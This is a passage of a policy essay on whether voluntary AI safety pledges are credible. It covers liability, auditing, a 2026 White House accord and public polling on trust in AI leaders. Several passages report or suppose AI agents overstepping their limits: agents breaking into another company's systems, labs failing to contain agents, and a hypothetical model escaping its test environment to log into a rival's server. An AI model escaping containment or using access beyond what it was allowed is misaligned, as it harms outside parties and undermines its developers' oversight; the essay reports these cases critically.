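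Liability can move those costs back to the company. Someone harmed by an AI system can sue its developer, and a court can order compensation. This adds to F, the formal penalty in the earlier model, without requiring an inspector or a detailed rulebook, because the injured person has a strong reason to detect the harm and pursue it. Even an executive who doesn't care about the public has to consider the lawsuits. In the two-company table, liability would lower both companies' profit from releasing early.

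But liability works only if the victim can trace the harm to a particular model. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of liability is weakest for the largest disasters. A broken promise that hurts nobody may bring no lawsuit. These limits may be why Pascal also asks for regulation.

Duball observes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that liability is hard to assess without concrete rules. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws would apply to harm done by chatbots. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit because its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence under California law. If they win, developers will have a much clearer idea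 of their liability for losing control of an agent.

Others focus on who controls the rules. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In an earlier commentary, *The empty national AI policy framework*, he had written that "Power does not regulate itself". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, also doubted self-policing, but he told NPR that it was crucial for the laboratories' intentions to match the public interest, which is closer to the argument from character.

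### Detection, rule-writing and trust in regulators

Penalties do not deter companies if breaches stay hidden. Duball reports Trump saying that it is "very hard" to send someone in to inspect such complex models. *Making Things Stick* (Heyes, 1998), a survey of research on environmental enforcement, lists poor information, limits on penalties and companies' efforts at evasion as the regulator's main difficulties. In the weeks before an August 2026 event co-hosted by LawAI (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents. When such a failure stays inside a company's systems, outsiders may learn of it only if the company tells them, and heavier penalties could make companies less willing to disclose it.

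Larger fines can compensate for poor detection only up to a point. In the earlier model, if the chance of detection falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the fine needed to make an insincere leader keep the pledge rises from 120 to 920, which a court may refuse to impose or a company may be unable to pay. It is better to improve detection with the help of employees. Ayres and Braithwaite describe coal mine safety directors who took inspectors aside and led them to hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix. Friendly inspectors received more of these tips than tough ones, but an agency that never punished anyone would have received fewer, since informants also hoped to escape punishment themselves. AI companies have such insiders too. According to a New York Times report that Duball summarises, OpenAI's management ignored staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. Employees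 can report only the breaches they know about, so their help does little against a danger that everyone in the laboratory has missed.

Someone also has to write the rules. Congress is at an impasse over AI, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force. The people who know enough to write up-to-date rules mostly work for the AI companies, which creates a risk of regulatory capture, where the rules serve the firms they are supposed to restrain.

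Ayres and Braithwaite propose that the state negotiate the goal and leave companies to work out how to reach it. *Regulatory Theory*, a collection on Braithwaite's work and its successors, explains that under what he called enforced self-regulation, businesses have a large role but the state still sets norms, monitors and enforces. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends something similar for AI. It urges governments to accept the shared standards that company leaders proposed at a G7 summit, if officials and civil society join the process and the results are enforceable. That would ease the shortage of expertise, but it wouldn't create the political will to enforce anything. Braithwaite himself thought that regulators must rely heavily on persuasion in industries that change too quickly for detailed rules.

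Finally, the public has to trust the regulator. A person who believes an audited pledge is relying on the inspector's competence and independence instead of the chief executive's honesty. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, discuss a government department that deployed its staff too inflexibly to adjust its inspections, and ask how much theories like the pyramid can help such a regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that tit-for-tat works best when the same inspectors deal with the same few companies for years, and that inspectors also become captured or corrupt under these conditions. The frontier AI industry meets one of these conditions because it has very few companies.

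Adding a second inspector to watch the first raises the question of who watches the second. Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving a public interest group, such as a trade union or an environmental organisation, all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with companies and the same right to sue. Groups could compete for the role, so one that grew too friendly with the industry would risk losing it. This arrangement arguably requires less trust than one executive's promise, because several parties with different interests would all have to fail at once. But it also requires openness, and the White House finished its framework for testing AI models without disclosing the terms.

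## The view that AI companies can police themselves

Ayres and Braithwaite were willing to let companies regulate themselves as long as a government stood ready to take over if they abused the privilege. Several AI company leaders see much less need for the government. On 15 September 2026, two weeks before the White House accord, Sam Altman said at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual customer conference, that AI companies were capable of regulating themselves. "We will get it right," he promised (Martin, 2026, *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe*).

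A researcher who had just left Anthropic wrote in a viral post that unchecked AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Altman thought the world was "right to be afraid". He said companies would "slow down or stop" if they couldn't keep safety well ahead of their models' abilities. But his reason for trusting them was that "we are going to do the right thing because it's the right thing", which will persuade only people who already think well of him. Other supporters of self-policing make a stronger case, because their reasons would apply even to an executive with no scruples.

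### Expertise, speed, ruin and rivals

At the same conference, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, called safety an "engineering problem" and said that AI companies, rather than outsiders, should decide whether to release a new model. He said a company that lost confidence in its product should "take a pause", but he saw no need for new laws. Huang is right that the people who train a model know far more about it than a visiting inspector could learn in a week. They know which tests it failed and what they changed afterwards, and they can rerun a test the same night.

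AI companies know less about the people who might misuse their models than about the models themselves. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has capabilities "that no private company can replicate", including access to classified intelligence and expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A company's engineers can record how fully a model answers questions about nerve agents, but they may need secret research they have never seen to judge whether those answers would save an attacker time.

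Supporters also argue that laws can't keep up with the technology. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who announced the accord alongside Trump, made a version of this argument when he called an earlier task force's proposals obsolete. The industry can move at a speed that a legislature would struggle to match. The week before Dreamforce, Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, said his company was working with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others on "a voluntary effort now, with or without government support". About three weeks later, six companies had signed a text and agreed to keep meeting to update their standards as models improve.

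Some rules stay relevant longer than others, though. A law that prescribed a particular test for dangerous abilities might be useless within a year, but New York's requirement to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours will still make sense for the next generation of models.

Trump argued that the risk of ruin gives AI companies a reason to police themselves, telling reporters that "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Mark Zuckerberg had made a similar point on X after Altman's speech, writing that laboratories face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. He also thought that any laboratory that neglected alignment, the work of making models behave as their makers intend, would "fall behind".

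If Zuckerberg is right that neglecting alignment is bad for business, a company loses nothing by keeping a safety pledge and would behave safely without one. This is plausible for some kinds of safety, since few customers will pay for an assistant that ignores instructions or deletes their files. It is much less plausible when a model helps someone make a weapon, because that customer is getting what he asked for.

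Liability covers more cases, but a company can't lose more than it has. According to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company worth that much could skip a test before releasing a model, and that skipping it added a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would destroy the company and cost the public $10 trillion. The owners' expected loss from skipping the test would be $14 billion, and the public's would be $100 billion. If releasing earlier were worth $20 billion to the owners, they would gain $6 billion on average by taking the risk. If the accident would instead cost $1 trillion, which the company could just about pay, the owners and the public would expect to lose the same $10 billion. Zuckerberg's argument works in that case, as long as a court makes the company pay.

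Ruin also follows accidents, and a company can skip tests and break its promises for years without having one. Altman seems to recognise that investors can make caution harder. He said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion privately at the same time.

The remaining argument is that rivals will watch one another. "They're really going to be policing each other," Trump said. Competitors have the skill to test each other's released models and a commercial reason to publicise any faults. But they can't easily see what happens during training or inside a rival's internal systems, where several of the failures that preceded the accord began. They also share a reputation, as the chemical companies did after Bhopal. If Anthropic exposed a serious breach at Google, Congress might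 respond with a law that applied to Anthropic too, so both companies might prefer to settle the matter privately at their next meeting.

At the White House, Huang said that "Safety is how trust is earned". On his account, companies must do the work before they are trusted, whereas Altman had asked for trust in advance. But good safety work usually produces no news, and in the earlier model a quiet period raised an observer's opinion of a company much less than a scandal lowered it. Companies that want credit for being careful therefore need a way to show outsiders what they do, and the accord proposes audits.

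### The accord of 29 September 2026

Trump and six executives signed the accord in the East Room of the White House. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. When Axios asked the White House for comment that afternoon, before the text was out, it replied, "Turn on TRUTH notifications". Trump then published the accord on his social network, Truth Social. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the document is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

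The title is misleading because superintelligence usually means an AI far more capable than any human. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that Trump signed an order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The accord therefore applies to the frontier models that companies are building now. The accord also has a plainer heading, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123.

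Of the seven companies that made the 2023 White House commitments, only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the accord's six signatories. Microsoft and Amazon made those commitments but did not sign the accord, although Microsoft had agreed in May 2026 to let American officials evaluate its new models. No foreign company signed, although Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai had joined the Seoul commitments. A developer that stayed out can still benefit if the accord makes Congress less eager to regulate the industry, which is the free riding described earlier.

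The companies wrote much of the content themselves. According to Scribner and colleagues, Zuckerberg said the leaders had drafted a list of principles, including reviews of internal controls and several layers of auditing.

Suppose that a model escapes from its test environment and logs in to another company's server, roughly the kind of failure that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed before the signing. Under the first of the four layers, the company should already be monitoring the model, in training and after release, for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It should also ensure that its models don't get into other systems in unintended ways, so an alarm should sound. The second layer, an internal team, should make sure that the alarm works and that engineers fix the fault. The third, an external auditor, should test the same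 controls independently, perhaps by staging an escape. The fourth, a committee of independent directors, should receive reports from all of these people and see that the company deals with the problems they found.

Large banks organise their controls in a similar way, but they also have a public supervisor that can demand their records and punish them. The accord has no such supervisor. The auditor reports to the company's board, so in the example the public might never hear about the escape.

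That is odd, because the signatories wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence, and that companies should develop their technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". Zuckerberg also stressed public confidence in his remarks at the White House, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Private audits may well make a company behave better, because directors who read a bad report can insist on changes, but the audits give outsiders no new evidence. Someone who doubted Meta's safety work before the audit would have the same reasons to doubt it afterwards, unless Meta published the results.

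Some press reports made the accord sound firmer than it is. The Indian news agency ANI, in a story that webindia123 carried, wrote that the document "mandates" the four layers and that companies "are required" to adopt internal controls. In the accord, the companies say only that they "should", and the former Treasury official Connor Martin had already pointed out that this word is weak.

The four layers also don't include Altman's promise to "slow down or stop". They are meant to find faults and get them repaired, which a company could do while still selling the faulty model. In this respect the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which included a promise to stop.

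Trump and Johnson were open about the lack of enforcement. Johnson described the accord as "a statement of principles" and its commitments as voluntary. Trump compared it to a constitution, praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and called the agreement "morally binding". The accord sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International reported in *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

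### Critics and the December deadlines

Much of the criticism was about the people making the promise. *Newsweek*'s commentary, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised, suggested that morality was perhaps the last word anyone would associate with American boardrooms. Two weeks earlier, in response to the Dreamforce speeches, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had objected to leaving decisions about AI to "a handful of the richest people in the world". Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, said that the public couldn't trust technology oligarchs to regulate themselves. Sanders and Bannon agree on little else, so distrust of self-policing isn't confined to one party.

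Supporters of self-policing can answer that liability and competition work on greedy executives too, but that does little to answer a different criticism, that the accord gives nobody outside the companies any power. If an auditor found a serious fault and the board ignored it, the accord would give no official the right to know about it, let alone to act. In a commentary whose headline called the gap a "giant loophole", Avani Desai asked who would audit the auditors (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, and so has an obvious commercial interest in the answer.

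The accord also had no dates until December. In early October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and that evening the White House published a set of deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. For each deadline, the table adds the least a company could do and still claim to have kept its word.

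| Deadline | Commitment | The least demanding reading |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Give an existing team a new name |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract for work that begins later |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Publish a roadmap with distant dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Write down what the company already does |
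| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is complying | Try to arrange the meeting |

A company that takes the accord seriously will do far more than the right-hand column lists. The dates are still a real improvement, because the companies had no deadlines in September and outsiders can now catch some breaches. On 1 January 2027, a journalist can ask all six companies whether they have hired an auditor, and a company that refuses to answer will look bad. The task force also gives the companies someone in government to answer to, although it cannot impose penalties.

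The more important promises are harder to check, however. Outsiders can easily find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is very hard for them to find out whether the auditor saw everything. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline it does have and release its next model before the first audit is complete. The commitment to a board review is even weaker. Each company only "will aim" to have its committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The standards due that month are "internal", so each of the six companies may set a different minimum.

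As of 6 December, all of these dates were still to come. If the companies meet them, it will be hard to tell how much credit self-policing deserves. The first deadline falls one day before New York's RAISE Act takes effect, and internal controls and outside auditors also appear in draft state and federal rules, according to The News International. A company might hire an auditor in December because it promised to, or because it expects to need one anyway.

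### A substitute for law or a first step

The signatories disagree about what the accord is for. Huang wants no new laws. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the signing as settling the matter and wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei had called in September for governments to regulate the industry, and his fellow Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warned that leaving it unregulated would be "rolling dice with immense risks". Altman seems to hold both positions. Like Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, he applauded Amodei's call, but he then told the Dreamforce audience that companies could regulate themselves. OpenAI's blueprint counts the companies' voluntary commitments among the existing building blocks of a federal framework.

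If the accord is meant to replace law, it needs to work on its own, even when an executive looks for the least demanding reading of it. If it is a first step, it only needs to be better than nothing while legislators write something stronger, and it probably meets that standard.

The risk is that a temporary arrangement becomes permanent. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, published shortly before the accord, warned of "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability". Soft law means norms without legal force. The companies also meant their 2023 commitments to be temporary. Three years later, four of the seven signed another voluntary text, on the same day that an AI bill failed to pass the Senate.

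Voluntary practice sometimes becomes law. AI companies published safety frameworks voluntarily before New York required them, and legislators could also require the four layers. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" and promised to carry them out whether or not anyone requires it. They set no date or trigger for codification, which is probably why Huang and Amodei could both sign.

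## Whether people trust AI leaders and whether that shapes belief in their pledges

The signatories hoped that the accord's four layers would give the public confidence, at a time when trust in AI leaders was low. On 30 September 2026, the day after the signing, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 3 percent of American adults had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 21 percent had some. Another 29 percent had "not so much", and 45 percent had none at all. Quinnipiac must have finished most or all of its interviews before the accord was public, so the figures describe how much people trusted AI leaders before they could respond to it.

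In the earlier model, observers believed a voluntary pledge exactly as much as they believed its maker was sincere. If people reason that way, roughly three quarters of Americans should doubt the accord. But pollsters usually ask only about the leader, so it is mostly an assumption that people who distrust the leader also doubt the pledge.

### Nine executives, one by one

In August 2026 the broadcaster CNBC and Generation Lab, a Washington research company, published a poll asking Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine technology executives to act responsibly on AI. *AI has failed to win people's trust* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the sample size as 1,088. In the table, the shares who trust each executive come from TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026), and most of the exact shares who don't come from *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins,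 2026).

| Executive | Company | Trust | Don't trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35% | 65% |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31% | 69% |
| Elon Musk | xAI | 30% | 70% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29% | 71% |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | 26–29% | about 70% |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | 26% | about 75% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24% | about 75% |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir | 21% | 79% |
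| Alex Karp | Palantir | 19% | 81% |

Huang's trust figure is inferred from his place between Zuckerberg and Pichai in TechSpot's ranking. His distrust figure is rounded and comes from Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young*.

Press accounts of this poll disagree. Gizmodo put distrust of Altman at about 75 percent, which would make him as distrusted as Amodei instead of the second most trusted person on the list. Wilkins's 69 percent is more likely to be right, because it and the 31 percent trust figure in TechSpot add up to 100. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) opens by saying that "more than three in four" distrust Amodei, which is slightly more than the 75 percent in its headline. Lahiri's article is about public opinion in America and Europe but doesn't mention that every respondent was under 35.

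A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about three points, so the order of Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg means little. The closeness of the scores is more surprising. A trial and a long magazine investigation had examined Altman's honesty that spring, while Amodei had made a point of being candid about AI's dangers, yet Altman scored seven points higher. People ranking these men by their safety records would probably not have put them in this order. Respondents may have been judging technology executives as a class, with a little extra distrust for Palantir, which supplies surveillance and military software.

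### People who have no opinion

Wherever two outlets give exact figures for the same executive, the percentages who trust and distrust him add up to 100. The poll therefore seems to have reported no "don't know" answers, although many people don't know who some of these executives are.

In April 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 2,000 American adults for their opinions of several technology executives. Half said they were not familiar with Amodei, according to Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026), while 12 percent viewed him favorably, 13 percent unfavorably and 24 percent neither. Altman was better known but viewed more negatively on balance. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports that 31 percent were not familiar with him, 18 percent viewed him favorably and 28 percent unfavorably.

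Among people who had an opinion, about 48 percent viewed Amodei favorably, compared with 39 percent for Altman, the reverse of their order in the Generation Lab poll. The two polls covered different age ranges and asked different questions, and a person can like an executive without trusting him. But Amodei's low trust score may largely reflect his obscurity. Respondents who had never heard of him and had to choose between "trust" and "don't trust" had a sensible reason to choose the second, because few people would trust a stranger with something dangerous.

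The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, published a Morning Consult poll from January. Of 1,801 respondents, 26 percent viewed Altman favorably, 30 percent viewed him unfavorably and 44 percent had no opinion. Only 18 percent had no opinion of Zuckerberg, who has been famous for far longer, and 49 percent viewed him unfavorably.

Quinnipiac avoided the problem of unfamiliar names by asking about "the leaders of AI companies" as a group, and only about 2 percent gave no answer. But people can distrust a group without having any particular member in mind. On 6 May 2026, Morning Consult gave 1,048 adults lists of positive and negative statements about American AI companies. Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, reports that only 12 percent agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, but only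 28 percent agreed that the companies are run by people who are not trustworthy. At least 60 percent therefore agreed with neither statement.

The share of Americans who distrust AI leaders is 74 percent or 28 percent, depending on the question. Both figures can be accurate, because someone with a vague suspicion of AI executives will say "not so much" when asked how far they trust them, but may not agree that the executives are untrustworthy. A promise might still win over such a person, but it is much less likely to win over someone whose distrust is settled.

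YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a daily question from 13 November, asks Americans to rate "the leaders of major AI companies". The words "in general" invite respondents to judge a leader's character across all of his or her affairs, whereas Generation Lab asked only about acting responsibly on AI. A respondent could think that Pichai is honest in his dealings and still doubt that he would delay a profitable model. YouGov also asks how trustworthy the leaders seem, which differs from asking whether the respondent would rely on them. Comparing its results with Generation Lab's or Quinnipiac's therefore can't show whether trust rose or fell after the accord, which would require asking the same question before and after.

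### Trust in the companies

People think better of individual AI companies than of the people who run them. Morning Consult regularly asks Americans whether they trust particular brands "to do the right thing". In March and April 2026, 32 percent trusted OpenAI a lot or some, 23 percent trusted it not much or not at all, and 44 percent had no opinion. For Anthropic the figures were 17, 9 and 73 percent. But when Morning Consult asked in May whether "AI companies" could be trusted to use AI responsibly, those who said no outnumbered those who said yes by 14 points. People seem to think better of a product they know than of the industry that makes it.

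People's opinion of a company can also differ from their trust in its chief executive. Axios (2026) reported in May that Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the most visible brands in America. Three months later, young Americans trusted Anthropic's chief executive less than OpenAI's. Anthropic therefore has an advantage if people judge a pledge by the company that makes it, but may have none if they judge it by the person who signs it.

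AI companies have a poor reputation, but some other industries have a similar or worse one. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults, 27 percent said AI companies do more good than harm and 37 percent said the opposite. Oil and gas companies scored about the same, at 25 and 40 percent, while only 7 percent said tobacco companies do more good than harm. In Britain, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people have negative opinions of AI firms, but that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

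Morning Consult ranked AI the tenth most distrusted of the 198 brand categories it tracks in the United States. Tobacco ranked first and chemicals second, even though the chemical industry began policing itself more than three decades ago, partly to repair its reputation. This suggests that an industry can police itself for a generation without becoming widely trusted. But the ranking doesn't show whether self-regulation earned the industry any trust, because nobody knows how low chemical brands would rank without it.

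Americans' distrust is growing even as they use AI more. Morning Consult found that the share who use chatbots rose from 31 percent in May 2024 to 49 percent in April 2026. Net trust, the share who trust AI brands minus the share who don't, peaked at about 12 points in October 2025 and fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, though its question covers businesses that use AI as well as those that build it. How much people use AI is therefore a poor guide to whether they believe safety pledges, as Hardin's account would predict.

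Trust is much higher in some other countries. Morning Consult put net trust in ChatGPT at 80 points in Nigeria, 73 in India, 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments made the same promise to all of these audiences, who presumably believed it to very different degrees.

### Politics, money and dislike of AI

A poll can show that someone distrusts Musk without showing much about why. In the spring of 2026, Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) asked 1,087 adults open-ended questions and recorded their spoken answers. When asked what they thought of Musk owning Grok, xAI's chatbot, people answered based more on how they already felt about Musk than on the chatbot. Most respondents also had little to say about particular AI companies because they didn't know enough to tell them apart.

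Trust in AI companies has become more partisan. According to Axios, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points. Axios suggested that Donald Trump's embrace of the industry since returning to office may be reassuring Republicans. Morning Consult found a similar split across AI brands. Democrats' net trust fell from a peak above 12 points in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18.

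Anthropic was an exception, with a gap of only 1 point, after it angered the Trump administration by refusing to let its technology be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Slingshot's respondents praised the refusal across party lines. The question had just told them about it, but they were reacting to something the company had done.

Because the companies' leaders signed the accord beside Trump, some Democrats may now believe it less and some Republicans may believe it more, whether or not the companies hire their auditors.

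Trust also differs by income. Morning Consult found that people earning $100,000 or more trusted AI companies to use AI responsibly by a net 11 points, while people earning under $50,000 distrusted them by a net 22 points. In the Generation Lab poll, nearly 80 percent of the young respondents were negative about the American economy and 46 percent had a favorable view of democratic socialism, according to Gizmodo. Many people with those opinions would probably distrust nine very rich executives in any industry. In *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI*, Stewart and Tanner (2026) see the current backlash as the continuation of a decade of falling trust in technology firms among young people, which began before most people had heard of Altman or Amodei.

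Dislike of AI may explain some people's distrust of AI leaders, but it can't explain all of it. Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Even if everyone who expected more harm than good also distrusted the leaders, at least 21 percent of Americans distrust them without expecting AI to do them more harm than good.

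People also mean different things when they say a leader won't act responsibly. The most widely accepted negative statements in Morning Consult's survey were that AI products have spread misinformation (39 percent) and that they threaten jobs (38 percent), and the accord covers neither problem. A voter who distrusts Zuckerberg because of false stories on Facebook might think him capable of keeping a model away from a virus laboratory, but the polls would still count her among those who distrust him.

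### What polls say about belief in promises

Verasight's June survey comes closer to the question. It told respondents that AI companies had proposed regulations for their own industry and asked what they thought of the proposals. Nine percent said the proposals were mainly designed to protect the public, because the companies were genuinely trying to prevent harm. Forty-three percent said they were mainly designed to benefit the companies, by favoring established firms and blocking competition. Fifteen percent thought the companies had both motives equally, and 33 percent weren't sure. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) interprets this as public doubt about the industry's own proposals.

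Among people under 30, 53 percent chose the cynical answer, compared with 39 percent of those aged 65 and over. But the share who believed in the companies' good intentions was between 8 and 10 percent in every age group. Younger people were more cynical mainly because fewer of them said they weren't sure (24 percent, against 38 percent of the oldest group). The Generation Lab poll may therefore exaggerate distrust among adults in general, since it covered only people under 35 and apparently reported no unsure answers.

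Laughlin found a similar result for sincerity. Only 13 percent agreed that AI companies are sincerely interested in limiting the harm their products do, and only 13 percent agreed that they are upfront about the risks. A third thought the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns.

Both surveys measure what people think of the companies' motives, which corresponds to q in the earlier model, the probability that the leaders are sincere. Neither measures whether people expect the companies to keep their promises. Someone with a very low opinion of Google's motives can still expect it to hire an auditor by 31 December, because failing to would be embarrassing. It is also possible to think Amodei is completely sincere and still expect Anthropic to break its promise if a rival gets too far ahead. If many people think in either of these ways, trust in leaders is a poor guide to belief in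 their pledges.

Slingshot's survey tested something like Amodei's case for candour. It quoted Musk's warnings that AI is a "fundamental existential risk" and more dangerous than nuclear warheads, and asked whether people trusted him to manage the risks. Many respondents took the warnings seriously, but a majority didn't trust him. Several pointed out, unprompted, that he was building the technology he warned about. Other leaders might earn more trust because Musk is so divisive, but the answers suggest that an executive can persuade people that AI is dangerous without persuading them that he is the right person to control it. For a safety pledge to work, he has to do both.

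Few people accept expertise as a reason to let AI companies police themselves. Verasight asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety. Only 15 percent chose the companies, even though that option included the reason that they "understand the technology better than regulators". Forty-nine percent chose the government, and 35 percent weren't sure.

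### Experiments on who makes a proposal

Polls like these can show that distrust and disbelief occur together, but not that one causes the other. Showing causation requires an experiment that changes who makes the promise, keeps the wording the same, and measures whether belief changes.

Verasight ran a similar experiment on a bill in its June survey. It asked half its sample about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to make AI companies transfer 50 percent of their stock to a publicly owned fund. The other half read the same proposal attributed only to "a Senator". Respondents were assigned to the halves at random, so any difference beyond chance must come from the name.

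Support was 64 percent among the 841 people who saw Sanders's name and 69 percent among the 849 who didn't. After allowing for the survey's weighting, that five-point difference has a margin of error of about five points, so it could be chance. The strength of people's opinions changed more clearly. With his name, "somewhat support" fell from 48 to 40 percent, while strong support rose from 21 to 24 percent and strong opposition from 12 to 15. Naming a famous politician seems to have pushed some people with mild views toward strong support and others toward strong opposition, and much of the effect cancelled out in the total.

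A pledge from Musk or Zuckerberg might work the same way, with admirers believing it more, critics believing it less, and the average hardly changing. But Verasight's test is only a rough guide, because Sanders is a politician, the proposal was a law, and the survey asked whether people supported it. Someone can think a promise is a good idea and still doubt that it will be kept.

Less is known about whether verification makes people trust companies more. Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* argues that people will be more likely to trust companies that show how they manage risk. Just Capital, a nonprofit that rates companies on public priorities, asked 2,012 adults in March 2026 to rank issues by importance, and preventing harm, keeping humans in charge and protecting privacy ranked highest. It didn't test whether people trusted a company more after seeing it demonstrate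 these things. Just Capital also reviewed 110 companies and found that 37 percent published principles for responsible AI, and only 16 companies mentioned preventing harm, deception and manipulation.

Checks make pledges more believable only if people trust whoever does the checking. Verasight asked whom people trusted more to decide whether an Anthropic model was safe, and 30 percent chose the American government, 14 percent chose Anthropic and 56 percent didn't know enough to say. The government was well ahead of Anthropic, but Americans don't trust it much either. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), only 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed.

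### An experiment that would test the link

None of these polls varies trust in an AI leader and then measures belief in a safety pledge, but a fairly simple experiment could. Every participant would read the same promise, for example that a company will have an outside expert test its next model and will delay the release if the expert finds a serious fault. The chief executive would be fictional, so that opinions about Musk or Trump don't affect the answers. Half the participants would read that this executive has kept several promises that cost the company a lot of money, and half that the executive has kept only promises that cost it little. The experiment would also vary the oversight. In one version nobody checks whether the company keeps its promise, in another an auditor publishes the results, and in a third a regulator can fine the company.

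Participants then estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely the company is to keep its promise. They should do this before they say how much they trust the executive, since people who have just declared their distrust may feel obliged to give an estimate that matches it. The trust question is still needed to confirm that the two descriptions produced different levels of trust.

The table gives invented results of the kind that would favor the view that checks matter more than character.

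| Average belief that the company will keep its promise | Nobody checks | Auditor publishes results | Regulator can fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive with a good record | 60 | 65 | 75 |
| Executive with a weak record | 30 | 50 | 70 |

The executive's record makes a 30-point difference when nobody checks but only a 5-point difference when a regulator can impose a fine, so character matters less with a regulator. A fourth version, in which an industry body did the checking, would test whether people believe pledges that the industry polices itself. If it scored no better than "nobody checks", the companies would have little reason to expect the accord to build public confidence on its own.

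The gap between the two executives is easier to measure than the change in that gap. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points and the experiment compares only two of the columns, it would need about 1,100 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point change in the gap, and about 4,500 to detect a 5-point change. An ordinary poll could easily recruit 1,100 people.

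Using a fictional executive also has a drawback, because people have at least heard of the real ones. A second experiment could randomly attribute the same pledge to Nadella, Amodei, Zuckerberg or an unnamed chief executive. This would be closer to real life, but it would be harder to separate the effect of trust from the effects of politics and fame. It would work best if respondents could answer "not familiar".

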